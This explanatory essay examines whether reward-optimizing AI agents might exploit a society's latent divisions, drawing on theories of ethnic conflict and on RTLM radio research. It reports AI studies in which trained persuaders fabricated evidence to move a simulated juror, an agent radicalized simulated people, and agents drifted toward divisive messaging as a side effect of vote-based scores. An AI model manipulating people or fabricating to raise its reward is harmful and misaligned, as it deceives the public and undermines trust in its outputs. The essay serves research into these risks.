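# Could optimizing AI agents find and exploit a society's latent fault lines?

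## What the question asks

In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party of Austria began campaigning against a "Third Turkish Siege of Vienna", likening the country's Muslims to the Ottoman armies that besieged the city in 1529 and 1683. Ochsner and Roesel (2024), in *Activated History*, found that residents of the villages those armies had pillaged remembered the attacks well but showed no aversion to Muslims until the campaigns started. Anti-Muslim feeling and far-right voting then rose in those villages.

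A party leader made that connection on purpose. The question is whether an AI system rewarded for votes, clicks or changed opinions would make a similar one, either because somebody asked it to or because doing so increased its reward.

An early version of the idea comes from Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial*, which introduced the phrase "scissors statement". LessWrong's *scissors statements* page defines this as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement. In the narrated version of the story (Alexander, 2021), a company trains a network to predict which online posts will be controversial, and the staff make the mistake of testing it on themselves. The realistic question is narrower and concerns divisions that people already know about and mostly ignore.

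### Cleavages, fault lines and grievances

A cleavage is a lasting division between groups in a society, along lines such as religion, language, region or class. Some political scientists use a stricter definition, which Jolly's encyclopedia article *Cleavages* traces to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan. Their 1967 definition requires a social difference, people who identify with their side of it and will act on that identity, and an organization, such as a party, that expresses it. This doesn't help much with latent divisions, because a division with a party behind it is already active in politics.

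Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, uses the word in the looser way. He wrote that a competent ethnographer could go to almost any country and list dozens of differences among its people, from dialects to marriage rituals. The people would acknowledge these differences if asked, but would treat very few as a reason to divide politically. A latent fault line in this sense is a difference that people know about but that does not currently shape how they vote, associate or fight. Posner's example from Northern Ireland is the line between Presbyterians and Episcopalians, which matters far less politically than the one between Protestants and Catholics. Cultural differences normally stay latent, and Posner cites an estimate by James Fearon and David Laitin that Africa has seen one instance of ethnic violence for every 2,000 that cultural differences alone would have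 predicted.

Activation is the process by which a latent fault line comes to shape political behaviour. Posner measured it by asking Chewa and Tumbuka villagers on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi whether they would vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, and whether they would marry one of its members. Activation comes in degrees. In Malawi, the two groups had backed rival parties since multiparty elections began in 1994, and relations were often antagonistic, but as of Posner's writing the hostility had never produced outright violence.

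A historical grievance is a remembered wrong that one group attributes to another. It can appear in schoolbooks for generations without having any effect. The campaign linked the sieges to present-day arguments about integration. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The political power of historical narratives* (2024), Ochsner said that Austrians learn about the sieges at school but had tended not to make that connection.

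Posner told Fayyad (2018), in *What Drives Political Divides*, that the competition for power comes first. Politicians then search a "grab bag of cultural and historical grievances" for a story that justifies the split they need. The view that leaders stir up group identity because it serves their own ends is called instrumentalism. If it is even partly right, much of the work of dividing a society is searching for a usable grievance, and optimized software also works by searching.

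### How an AI system is optimized

An AI agent, in current usage, is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the model as the "executive center" of a larger system and says it decides when to call on other modules, repeat an action or take a different path. An optimizing agent is an AI system that chooses its actions, or is trained, to raise a measured score.

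In optimization, someone picks a score, and the system makes many attempts and does more of whatever scores well.

For example, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave a language model a political candidate's biography and had it write two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, each played by a second language model, chose the statement they preferred. The researchers discarded the statement that lost the majority vote and trained the first model to make statements like the winner more probable. They did this for about a thousand biographies. An agent can also optimize without training, by testing variants on an audience and sending out whichever does best.

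The score sees only what its designer put into it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors before a simulated juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = (juror's final probability of conviction) − (juror's starting probability)

Nothing in that subtraction depends on whether the prosecutor's evidence was real, and invented evidence became much more common as training went on.

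An invented example shows how an agent could come to exploit a group division without being asked to. In one country, the Orrin live in the uplands and the Tesk in the delta. Seventy years ago a Tesk-led government flooded two Orrin valleys to make a reservoir. Every child learns about this, but it doesn't affect how anyone votes. An agent is now assigned to win votes for a plan to repair the water pipes. It writes about cost, health and civic pride, but 2% of its messages happen to blame the Tesk for both the flooded valleys and today's leaks. Suppose those messages win a voter 60% of the time and the others 50%, and the agent copies each kind in proportion to its success. The odds of a message blaming the Tesk then grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 20 rounds they have grown by a factor of about 38, and these messages make up roughly 44% of the output. If the two success rates were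 reversed, the messages blaming the Tesk would die out.

### Four claims

The Orrin story goes through only if several separate things are true. They are easier to judge apart:

- **Find:** the agent can locate the division.
- **Select:** its score favours using it.
- **Persuade:** the messages change attitudes.
- **Mobilize:** people act on them.

An agent could find a fault line with or without understanding the society. It might know the society well enough to name the latent division most likely to mobilize people, or it might know nothing useful and find that division by chance because one message in fifty happened to mention it. Listing a society's divisions is easy, as Posner's ethnographer shows, but telling which of the dozens would mobilize people is harder. The evidence here comes from tests of what models know about particular societies and from simulated populations, which are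 sets of language-model personas that stand in for real people. An agent that practises on a simulated population may find a fault line that exists only in the simulation. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared simulated social networks with survey answers and found that networks with plausible overall structure could still give the same persona quite different political contacts.

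Whether the score favours division depends on the audience and the rules of the contest. Even for an agent that knows the society perfectly, division may not raise the score. If the Orrin are 4% of voters, a message that delights them and offends everyone else loses. Backlash, in which an audience moves away from the position a message argues for, also lowers the score. Training experiments bear on this question, as does political science research on when leaders appeal to group divisions and when they don't. The training evidence so far is suggestive but somewhat indirect. In one of El and Zou's models, the share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric rose from about 27% to 30% after training for votes. Wei and colleagues found that fabrication and coercive language were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, though logical argument was also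 associated with it. Neither experiment counted appeals to old cleavages, so neither shows that scoring agents on votes or belief change favours such appeals.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or prefers. Researchers study it through experiments in which participants read messages or talk with a model, and through natural experiments that compare places that happened to be exposed to propaganda with places that were not. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative means, and efficacy is how far people change as a result. A model can manipulate constantly but crudely, without changing anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work with AI dealt mainly with public policy and drew on samples from the US and UK. A shift of a few points on a policy question does not show that someone has started to fear their neighbours.

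Mobilization means getting people who already agree to act. The best evidence suggests that it works separately from persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In their second study, the conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the effect on support for a petition was unrelated to the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while they raised signing mostly among people who had. An agent might therefore mobilize the Orrin without changing any opinions, if enough of them already resent the reservoir. Signing a petition takes little effort, but studies of RTLM,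 the radio station that broadcast during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, bear on mobilization to far more serious acts.

### Two routes

An AI system could exploit a fault line by two routes. In directed use, an operator asks it to create division. In the by-product route, the operator sets an ordinary goal, such as winning votes for the water pipes, and the agent creates division because doing so scores well on that goal.

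The more familiar worry is that people will deliberately use AI agents to exploit a society's fault lines. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe operators who run many AI personas at once. Their software could identify key communities and their beliefs, test variants of a message and spread the most effective ones. The paper presents the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and markets reward such behaviour.

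*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why an operator might want a divided public rather than one that agrees with him. In its model, a ruling elite needs a majority for each policy but does not know which policy it will want next, and each further point of opinion costs more to shift. Reversing a policy means moving two points of opinion if 52% of the public supports it, but forty if 90% does. The elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or nudges it towards an even split, and it moves towards that split faster when persuasion is cheaper. The result can reverse if a rival elite alternates in power, because each side then has a reason to move opinion to where the other will find it expensive to change. Polarization here means an even split over policy, which need not follow group lines or involve hatred, and the model does not address old grievances.

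In directed use, the operator can find and select the fault lines himself, so the open questions are whether the messages work and whether the model will write them. The model may resist. In the simulations of *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), campaign agents told to promote a false claim about the MMR vaccine argued against it in 97% of their messages. But those instructions contradicted the evidence, and historical grievances are often true. The sieges of Vienna happened, so a model that resists only false claims might still mention them.

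The by-product route depends much more on the agent's ability to find and select, since no human does either. It also raises the possibility of convergence, where separately run optimizers tend to settle on the same kind of message without being told to. If ten agents with ten different clients all drift towards messages about the drowned valleys, the cause is the audience and the score, and removing one bad operator would not solve the problem. Ranking algorithms on social media are a partial precedent. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how they amplify anger at out-groups, and how users then adapt their posts to whatever gets a response.

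*Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray, 2023) sets out goals for AI systems that closely match the two routes. One is "Don't make things worse as a side effect"; another is to resist deliberate attempts to escalate conflict. A safeguard for one may not help with the other. For example, a filter for divisive propaganda requests would not flag a request about water pipes, even if fulfilling it would worsen a conflict as a side effect.

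A model can also inflame a conflict without trying to raise any score, for instance by answering a journalist's question as if a documented atrocity were a matter of opinion. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) documents such failures and argues that tests of frontier models should cover them. These failures are a related but separate problem, because the model isn't searching for divisions.

### The missing experiment

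As of early December 2026, no published experiment is known to have tested the whole chain, in which an agent finds a latent fault line, a score favours it, and people change their minds and act.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, though it is a simulation. One language model talked with another that played a person, using 3,309 characters built from an American social survey. The first model identified a belief that mattered to the character. Over 30 turns, it then tried to make the character more extreme, either about that belief or about something trivial, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Both approaches worked, by measures that included coldness towards opponents, money pledged and willingness to go to war, but targeting the belief that already mattered had the larger effect on every measure.

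This resembles the Austrian sequence of finding what people care about and then inflaming it. But the beliefs were personal, such as the value of retirement or time outdoors, with no opposing group and no history behind them. The researchers told the influencer to radicalize its target, so the experiment has no bearing on the by-product route. Every target was also a language model, so a character declaring itself ready for war after a chat about retirement is weak evidence of what a retired person would do.

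Nobody has run the full version, because a faithful test would have to activate a real division among real people, and the outcome it measured would be harm to them. Ochsner and Roesel found that Turkish communities in Austria shrank in the affected places after the campaigns. The organizers of a much milder persuasion experiment, which used covert AI agents on Reddit, abandoned it after an ethical outcry. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments those agents left.

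So any answer has to draw on separate studies that are hard to combine. The Austrian villagers, the British petition signers and the simulated juror were responding to different things, and the experimenters scored them on different scales. Multiplying the success rate from one study by the success rate from another would not give the probability that an agent would set the Orrin against the Tesk.

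## How political scientists explain the activation of group divisions

For his book *Theft of an Idol* (1997), the political scientist Paul Brass investigated several local disputes in India, including an alleged rape, an alleged case of police brutality and the theft of a religious icon. He often could not establish what had happened or why, but he could more easily see how politicians used the disputes. When it suited them, they publicly described a dispute as "communal", meaning a conflict between religious communities. Brass argued that this description could itself help turn a local quarrel into a riot.

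*Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity* (Fearon and Laitin 2000) compares six books on ethnic conflict, including Brass's, to see what set off the violence. Three of the others, on Sudan, Rwanda and Yugoslavia, trace it directly to leaders trying to keep or seize power. In all three countries, the leader acted because of a struggle within his own ethnic group. President Nimeiri of Sudan, for example, made peace with southern rebels in 1972. By 1983 the Muslim Brotherhood had become the main threat to his rule in the north, so he abandoned the peace agreement and imposed Islamic law on the whole country. The civil war resumed, and southerners suffered as a result.

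### Why followers follow

This explains why a leader might start an ethnic conflict, but not why followers would join in when they suffer most of the harm. Fearon and Laitin thought instrumentalists had mostly skipped this question. They pointed out that Brass found the politicians' tricks transparent, yet assumed the Indian public fell for them. And if the public wanted the conflict all along, it seems wrong to blame the leaders.

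Followers may be reasoning sensibly from poor information. Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast proposed that when a ceasefire collapses, people may know only that at least one side broke it, not which, so they become more afraid of the other group even if their own leaders were responsible. Fearon and Laitin thought events in Rwanda closely matched this account. After the government and the mainly Tutsi rebels signed a power-sharing deal in January 1993, Hutu extremists sent out squads that killed 300 Tutsis in six days. The rebels then broke the ceasefire. Moderate Hutu politicians could not tell what the rebels intended and split over whether to trust them, as the extremists had hoped.

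Fearon and Laitin were most intrigued by the answer that the public often doesn't follow its leaders, at least at first. In their account, leaders let loose young men who want loot, status or revenge on a neighbour. "Weekend warriors" from Serbia rampaged through Bosnia with Kalashnikovs and went back to badly paid jobs on Monday. In Sri Lanka, gangs of unemployed Sinhalese youths attacked Tamil homes and shops, looting and settling old scores. Once such men start killing, the other side retaliates, and ordinary people have good reason to fear both the other side and the armed men on their own, who punish dissent. By then, backing the extremists may be the safest choice even for people who felt no hatred.

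If this is right, hatred is more a result of the violence than its cause. But it is a conjecture. Fearon and Laitin said that the six books they reviewed were not a random sample, and none examined in detail how nationalist groups recruited their fighters.

### Which division leaders choose

Posner argued that a leader's choice of which division to exploit depends on the size of the groups relative to the political arena. Chewas and Tumbukas differ in the same ways in Zambia and Malawi, but they are allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi. Each group is large enough in Malawi to serve as the base of a national coalition, while both are too small for that in Zambia.

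Suppose a border divides both the Orrin and the Tesk, the invented peoples who remember the drowned valleys, between two countries. The western country has 100 voters, of whom 45 are Orrin, 35 are Tesk and 20 are neither. An Orrin candidate who revives the story of the valleys and unites the Orrin needs only six of those 20 to win.

The eastern country has 1,000 voters, but again only 45 Orrin and 35 Tesk. There, 480 coastal voters compete with an alliance of small inland peoples that has 520 voters and includes both the Orrin and the Tesk. An Orrin leader who turns on the Tesk reduces his alliance to 485 votes, short of the 501 it needs. The flooding and the memory of it are the same in both countries, but only the western politician has a reason to bring up the flooding.

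Malawi and Zambia are only two countries, and they differ in ways other than group size. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, made Chewa the national language and pushed Tumbuka out of public life, which could by itself explain the hostility between the two groups there. One could reply that favouring the Chewas made sense for Banda because there were so many of them. Even so, group size can only narrow down which differences might become political divisions, because several of the dozens in a typical country will probably produce groups of a useful size.

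Fearon (1999), in *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together*, offers a reason why politicians so often prefer divisions based on descent. He argues that politicians competing for "pork", meaning benefits such as government jobs and contracts that everybody wants, have to limit how many people share it. If 55 people share 1,000 units of pork, each gets about 18, but if 90 people share it, each gets about 11. The winners therefore want a majority that isn't much bigger than it needs to be, and they need a way to keep latecomers out. Ancestry does this much better than party membership, because anyone can join a party but people can't easily change their ancestry.

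Many political issues are not like this. When most people's preferences cluster around a moderate position, as they often do on taxes and public spending, Fearon expected politicians to compete for the middle. When preferences are polarized by group, as they may be over which language the state should use, a coalition can form along group lines even without pork. So the subject of a campaign could affect whether group appeals win votes. A message that sets the Orrin against the Tesk is more useful when the question is whether the uplands or the delta get new water pipes first than when it is how much the country should spend on repairing its pipes.

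### Splitting a majority

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that a politician who keeps losing can win by raising a new issue that divides the majority. He called this kind of manoeuvre "heresthetic". It differs from persuasion because voters keep their opinions but start voting on a different issue.

The most useful issue for a losing leader is one that splits the other side's voters without splitting his own. Suppose two parties disagree about farm taxes, and one of them wins every election by 60 votes to 40. Its supporters are 35 Orrin and 25 Tesk, while the losing party's are 30 Orrin and 10 Tesk. The losing leader then promises to make the Tesk pay compensation for the drowned valleys. He loses his 10 Tesk supporters but gains 25 Orrin from the other party, and wins with 55 votes. If his own supporters had been 20 Orrin and 20 Tesk, he would have lost 20 votes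 and gained 25, leaving him with 45 and still in the minority.

Riker's main historical case was the United States before the Civil War. Democrats won most presidential elections in the decades before 1860, and in Riker's telling their opponents tried one issue after another until the expansion of slavery divided northern Democrats from southern ones. Abraham Lincoln then won the presidency with about 40% of the vote. Slavery was far more than a campaign device, and critics, notably Gerry Mackie, have disputed Riker's reading of the period. But the general process resembles optimization. Losing politicians try many issues, most of which fail, and the few that divide the majority survive. Riker compared this process to natural selection.

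### The supply of hatred and the demand for it

Posner and Riker explain why a politician would want to raise a group division, but they say less about why voters would believe what he tells them about the other group. In *The Political Economy of Hatred*, Glaeser (2004) models both the politicians, who supply stories about an out-group's crimes, and the voters, who decide whether to check those stories.

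In the model, an out-group is dangerous with probability θ. If it is dangerous, everyone hears a warning. If it is harmless, voters hear a warning only when a politician spreads a false one, which they expect to happen with probability φ. A voter who hears a warning and doesn't check it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

belief that the group is dangerous = θ / (θ + φ(1 − θ))

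Suppose voters initially think there is a 10% chance that the Tesk are dangerous, and a 20% chance that politicians would falsely call them dangerous if they were harmless. After hearing a warning, voters put the chance of danger at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. The warning more than triples their suspicion even though they know politicians might lie.

Voters could check whether the warning is true, but that takes effort. A voter who believes it will go to some trouble to avoid the Tesk, perhaps by shopping elsewhere or moving house. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 64% of that trouble, because the warning here has a 64% chance of being false. Voters don't check for the sake of voting wisely, because one vote almost never decides an election. An Orrin merchant with Tesk customers might check, while an Orrin farmer who never meets a Tesk probably wouldn't. Glaeser concluded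 that hatred spreads most easily against socially isolated groups.

The group also has to matter to politics. In the model, a candidate spreads hatred of a group when his opponent's policies would benefit it. Opponents of redistribution therefore stir up hatred of poor minorities, and supporters stir up hatred of rich ones. Glaeser used this to explain the American South. In the 1880s the Populists proposed redistribution that would have helped poor people, both black and white, and their opponents responded by stirring up hatred of black people. Racial demagoguery declined after left-wing southern politicians also embraced segregation, because the two sides no longer differed much in how they would treat black people and politicians had less to gain from it.

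Glaeser's model appears to contradict Posner's finding that small groups get left alone, but the two describe different uses of a group. Posner's politician needs a group large enough to support him. In Glaeser's model, a politician gains less from spreading hatred of a group when that group has more votes, so the most attractive targets are people with little political power, who can't do much to punish him. Blaming a small group can therefore win votes even where appealing to its grievances would not.

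Glaeser observed that the stories are as often true as false, but that the true ones contain little information because they concern ancient events or a small part of the hated group. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, reminded Serbs of a defeat by the Turks in 1389. An earlier version of *The Political Economy of Hatred* referred to "stories of past atrocities" and held that the reality of past crimes has little to do with how much people hate. This limits what fact-checking can do. A fact-checker who looks into the drowned valleys will confirm that a Tesk-led government flooded them, but that is almost no evidence about whether the Tesk alive today are dangerous, which is what Glaeser's voter needs to know.

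New technology can increase or reduce hatred between groups. Glaeser suggested that cheap newsprint may explain why antisemitism and anti-black hatred soared in the late nineteenth century, but better information technology also makes stories easier to check. He left the net effect as an empirical question. A language model makes hateful stories easier both to produce and to check. It can write the story and also answer a sceptical reader's questions about it, though the answers help only people who have a reason to ask.

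Competition might restrain politicians too. *Expressive Politics* (2022) presents a model in which candidates avoid stirring up anger between groups when people broadly agree on politics and communication is open, because the anger would make voters demand more extreme policies. That restraint breaks down when people disagree more and communication becomes siloed. A chatbot that talks to each voter in private would be an extreme case of siloed communication, although the model was not built for chatbots.

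Some evidence supports the general idea that the supply of group appeals depends on political conditions. Ash, Mukand and Rodrik analysed 60,000 televised US political advertisements from 2000 to 2018 and found that higher inequality affected how much identity politics candidates supplied. Glaeser's historical cases illustrate his model more than they test it. He also takes the groups as given, so the model can explain why politicians would target the Tesk but not why anyone thinks of them as a group.

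### Myths, emotions and demobilization

*Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice?* (Kaufman 2006) challenges instrumentalism most directly. Kaufman argued that leaders can provoke extreme violence only where a group already has myths that justify hostility and already fears for its survival. Politicians can use these myths but usually didn't create them, and the myths limit what they can do. Milošević, for instance, drew on stories about Kosovo that the linguist Vuk Karadžić had popularized in the nineteenth century. Myths do change, however. French and German textbooks described the other country as a hereditary enemy before the Second World War but had stopped by the 1960s.

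Kaufman tested this theory against two rationalist ones in Sudan and Rwanda. His best argument is that if the leaders were using ethnicity to stay in office, their strategies were poor ones. Nimeiri allied himself with his strongest rivals, who soon replaced him. The Rwandan extremists carried out a genocide and lost power, as Kaufman thinks they could have predicted. He thinks the Rwandan case makes sense only if the extremists believed their own ideology and cared about it more than about keeping power.

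Kaufman disagrees with Fearon and Laitin about what northern Sudanese wanted. Kaufman wrote that Nimeiri gave up on peace because his rivals' aggressive policy was more popular. Fearon and Laitin, relying on Francis Deng's interviews with northerners, wrote that Nimeiri's earlier moderate policy had matched public opinion. The disagreement matters because if the public already wanted confrontation, Nimeiri was following public opinion, and a persuader would have had little left to do.

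Fearon and Laitin also objected that myths are too flexible to explain much. Rwandan political mythology justified genocide in 1994, but in the 1970s and 1980s it had justified a peace in which Tutsis were shut out of politics but took part in the economy. Since the mythology was present in both periods, it can't explain the difference between them. Kaufman partly agreed, writing that economic downturns changed leaders' incentives and help explain when the violence came. A reasonable compromise is that myths affect which divisions leaders can use, but that the timing depends partly on leaders' incentives.

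In a footnote to their review *Ethnic and Nationalist Violence*, Brubaker and Laitin (1998) summarize Roger Petersen's argument that resentment best explains ethnic violence in a broad range of eastern European cases. Resentment here is a feeling about rank, and it grows when a war, an occupation or the collapse of a state places one group above another that considers itself entitled to the higher position. On this view, a recent change in who gives orders to whom makes a division dangerous, and an old story about drowned valleys would matter mainly as a way to express anger about that change. Messages can't easily create a loss of status, though they can draw attention to one.

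V. P. Gagnon's account of Yugoslavia gives the least support to explanations based on propaganda. He argued that Serbian leaders used violence to demobilize their opponents, which did not require winning anyone over. In the 1980s, economic crisis and demands for democratic and market reform threatened the leaders' position. They provoked violence, first in Kosovo and then in Serb-inhabited parts of Croatia, so that ethnicity would replace reform as the main political issue. Many writers instead attribute the country's collapse to ethnic outbidding, a nearly opposite process in which two parties from the same group compete to look tougher on the other group.

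Gagnon argued that when the same leaders needed votes, they tried to look more moderate on ethnic issues than their opponents, which he called "ethnic underbidding". If he is right, an agent scored on votes in those elections might have learned to write about peace. Brubaker and Laitin valued the theory but thought the evidence one-sided, because Gagnon looked only at the Serbian leadership and similar points apply to Croatia's. They also cited Sri Lanka, where outbidding did lead to violence. They concluded that outbidding doesn't always occur or succeed, and that researchers still needed to work out when it does, for example under which electoral systems.

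### How rare the violence is

All of these arguments rest mainly on countries that had severe ethnic violence. Brubaker and Laitin warned that much of the literature picks its cases this way, and wrote that ethnic violence deserves attention "because it is appalling, not because it is ubiquitous". Peace between ethnic groups is the norm, and Fearon and Laitin's *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) attributes it to formal and informal institutions that usually contain disputes between individuals before the groups get involved. In one such arrangement, if an Orrin trader cheats a Tesk customer, other Orrin punish him, and the Tesk leave the punishment to them because they would likewise punish a Tesk who cheated an Orrin.

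Studying only violent cases can make a common condition look like a powerful cause. Imagine 2,000 pairs of neighbouring groups, of which one pair is at war. Researchers study the war and find that each side tells hostile stories about the other. But 1,000 of the 1,999 peaceful pairs tell hostile stories too, so a pair that tells them has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being at war. Kaufman's test has this weakness, since he deliberately chose two of the worst cases because he thought war was harder to explain than peace. Fearon and Laitin's six books have it too. An AI agent that looked for fault lines by collecting old grievances would have the same problem.

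The low base rate of ethnic violence is only partly reassuring, because a division can change how people vote or whom they trust long before anyone is hurt. The rate also counts outbreaks, not attempts. Nobody knows how many politicians have tried and failed to revive an old grievance, so we can't infer from the rarity of ethnic war how often such attempts succeed. If attempts often fail because they take a lot of resources and politicians give up early, automated attempts that need few resources could lead to more successes. More attempts might make little difference if the usual reason for failure is that institutions limit the damage.

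Large-scale violence also seems to require conditions that messages can't create. Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that a country's risk of civil war depends on conditions that favour insurgency, such as poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population. The country's ethnic and religious makeup did not explain the risk.

### A persuader with only messages

Most of the leaders in these studies had the backing of an army, a party or a state. An AI agent that writes messages has no such backing unless its client does. The theories differ on how much that matters.

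If Fearon and Laitin are right about why followers go along, an AI agent would be limited because it can't send armed men into a village to frighten moderates. It could spread rumours of attacks, but people can often find out whether the next village has burned down, and a false alarm gives them a reason to distrust later ones. The agent would be more dangerous where armed groups are already active and the rumours are plausible. Rwanda's RTLM radio is the best-studied case of messages and armed men working together. Under Gagnon's theory, messages alone would have even less power, because violence silenced the reformers.

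In Posner's and Fearon's accounts, group appeals work because they help someone win power and share out its benefits. An agent that belongs to no party has no jobs or contracts to offer, so voters have little reason to support it. If it worked for a candidate who could win, it would have the same incentives as any campaign manager, and it should favour divisions that produce a group of the right size. Riker's manoeuvre requires even less, because the agent only has to find an issue that splits the majority and get people talking about it. It doesn't need a militia or have to change anyone's opinions, though a candidate still has to be on the ballot to receive the votes.

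Glaeser's model allows a persuader of this kind the most influence, because in it, messages spread hatred. Making them cheaper to produce and deliver increases the supply, and isolated groups with few votes would be the most exposed. Brass's argument also implies that words can do harm without any organization behind them, at least when an incident has already happened. An agent that summarizes local news and describes an ambiguous fight as Orrin against Tesk has done what Brass accused politicians of doing, possibly without anyone intending it.

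In Kaufman's theory, an agent's success would depend mostly on its audience. Where people already have hostile myths and fear for their group's survival, chauvinist appeals are easy to make and popular, so a simple agent might do as well as a clever one. Without those conditions, even a very persuasive agent should fail to provoke serious violence. Petersen's theory suggests a similar limit, but the condition is a recent reversal of status.

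Some of these theories make conflicting predictions, so evidence could help decide between them. Posner's theory implies that if agents wrote campaign messages for the two countries where both the Orrin and the Tesk live, messages about the drowned valleys would win elections in the west and lose them in the east. Kaufman's implies that Orrin voters would respond similarly on both sides of the border, because they grew up with the same story. Glaeser's implies that the response would be weaker wherever Orrin and Tesk do business with each other.

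## What the studies of Rwanda's RTLM radio found

Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a semi-private station in Rwanda. It went on air in July 1993 with popular music, phone-ins and gossip, and quickly became the country's most popular station. Its presenters also portrayed the Tutsi minority, about a tenth of the population, as a threat to the Hutu majority. In April 1994 attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Hutu extremists then seized the government and organized a genocide in which soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. The genocide ended in July, when Tutsi-led rebels won the war. During those months RTLM was in effect the voice of the new government. Its presenters urged listeners to kill Tutsis and sometimes named people and places that killers then attacked. A United Nations tribunal convicted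 two of the station's founders at trial in 2003.

Many accounts treat RTLM as a main cause of the genocide. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, compared radio there to "the voice of God". Straus collected such claims in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* and found that hardly anyone had tested them. Researchers have now tried several ways of measuring the station's effects, but they still disagree about whether it increased the number of people who took part in the genocide.

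### Hills as an experiment

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared places that could receive RTLM with places that couldn't. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in. FM radio works best with a clear line between transmitter and receiver, and Rwanda is so hilly that one village may get a signal while the next one, behind a ridge, gets none. Reception therefore depended partly on where the hills were, which politics didn't determine.

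RTLM had two transmitters, one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weaker one in Kigali, the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used engineers' software, with the transmitters' positions and power and a digital terrain map, to predict whether each 90-metre square of land would receive the signal. He then estimated the share of each village's land that had reception, which averaged under a fifth.

The founders may have put the transmitters where they expected support, so he compared villages only with others in the same commune, a unit of local government containing about ten villages. He also adjusted for each village's altitude, how much the altitude varied within it, and its distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on which hills blocked the signal. As a check, he found no statistically significant links between these differences and population, roads,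 slopes or distance to the nearest town.

To measure participation, he counted prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 ordinary civilians for individual violence. His equation, which he fitted to 1,065 villages, was in essence

log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + adjustments

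The estimate of β was about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full reception would have roughly 65% more people prosecuted than a similar village with none. Few villages differed that much, and a more typical difference of about 22 percentage points in coverage was associated with 12–13% more prosecutions.

Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated that the courts would have prosecuted about 459,000 people, instead of 510,000, if no village had received RTLM. He therefore attributed 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of all participation, to the station. That figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 21,000, which implies a 95% range of very roughly 9,000 to 93,000. Prosecutions are also only a proxy for participation. An article from AAU, an association of American universities, puts the number of civilians who joined killing groups at about 240,000, less than half the number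 prosecuted. There is no village-level count of deaths, so estimating the number of victims from the 51,000 perpetrators is, as Yanagizawa-Drott wrote, speculative.

He ran two checks on whether the broadcasts themselves were responsible. First, he tested whether access to any radio increased violence, or made prosecutions more likely afterwards, by looking at reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station. He found no significant effect. Second, instead of prosecutions, he used a survey of about 2,400 households in which women reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better, but only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide.

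Richards, Baele and Coan (2019) complain in *Studying “Radio Machete”* that researchers have concentrated on RTLM and neglected Radio Rwanda, the state station, which also broadcast hostile rhetoric. Comparing the two therefore sets a very extreme station against a milder one, and can't isolate the effect of hostile content as cleanly as a comparison with a neutral station would.

RTLM's estimated effect also varied from place to place. It was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, perhaps because people who could read had access to Rwanda's independent newspapers. Among ordinary civilians, the effect was weaker where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because people thought it riskier to attack a larger group.

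### The village next door

Yanagizawa-Drott also found that reception in one village affected militia violence in others nearby. When the share of people with reception in villages within 10 kilometres rose by 18 percentage points, militia participation rose by about 48%. Reception further away made no detectable difference. He found no such spillover among ordinary civilians at any distance.

The effect is large mainly because a village has so many neighbours. The average village had about 4,850 people, while the villages within 10 kilometres had about 96,600 in total. Extending the signal to one more person in a nearby village had only about a fifth of the effect of extending it to one more person in the village itself, but the nearby villages had twenty times as many people. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 6,000 militia prosecutions to reception in the perpetrators' own villages and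 about 16,000 to reception in nearby villages.

If these estimates are right, people who could not receive the station joined militias because other people nearby could, so broadcasts persuading individual listeners can't be the whole explanation. Joining a militia is safer when many others join, so each recruit makes the next one easier to get. Perpetrators told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that reinforcements drove in from surrounding areas to lead bigger operations, and that these outsiders put the most pressure on local men. Militia violence also seemed to stay flat at low levels of radio coverage and to rise sharply once most of a village had a signal, though the estimates at each level of coverage are rough. We would expect this pattern if the broadcasts helped people coordinate, since a man who will join only if enough others do needs to know that they have heard the same thing.

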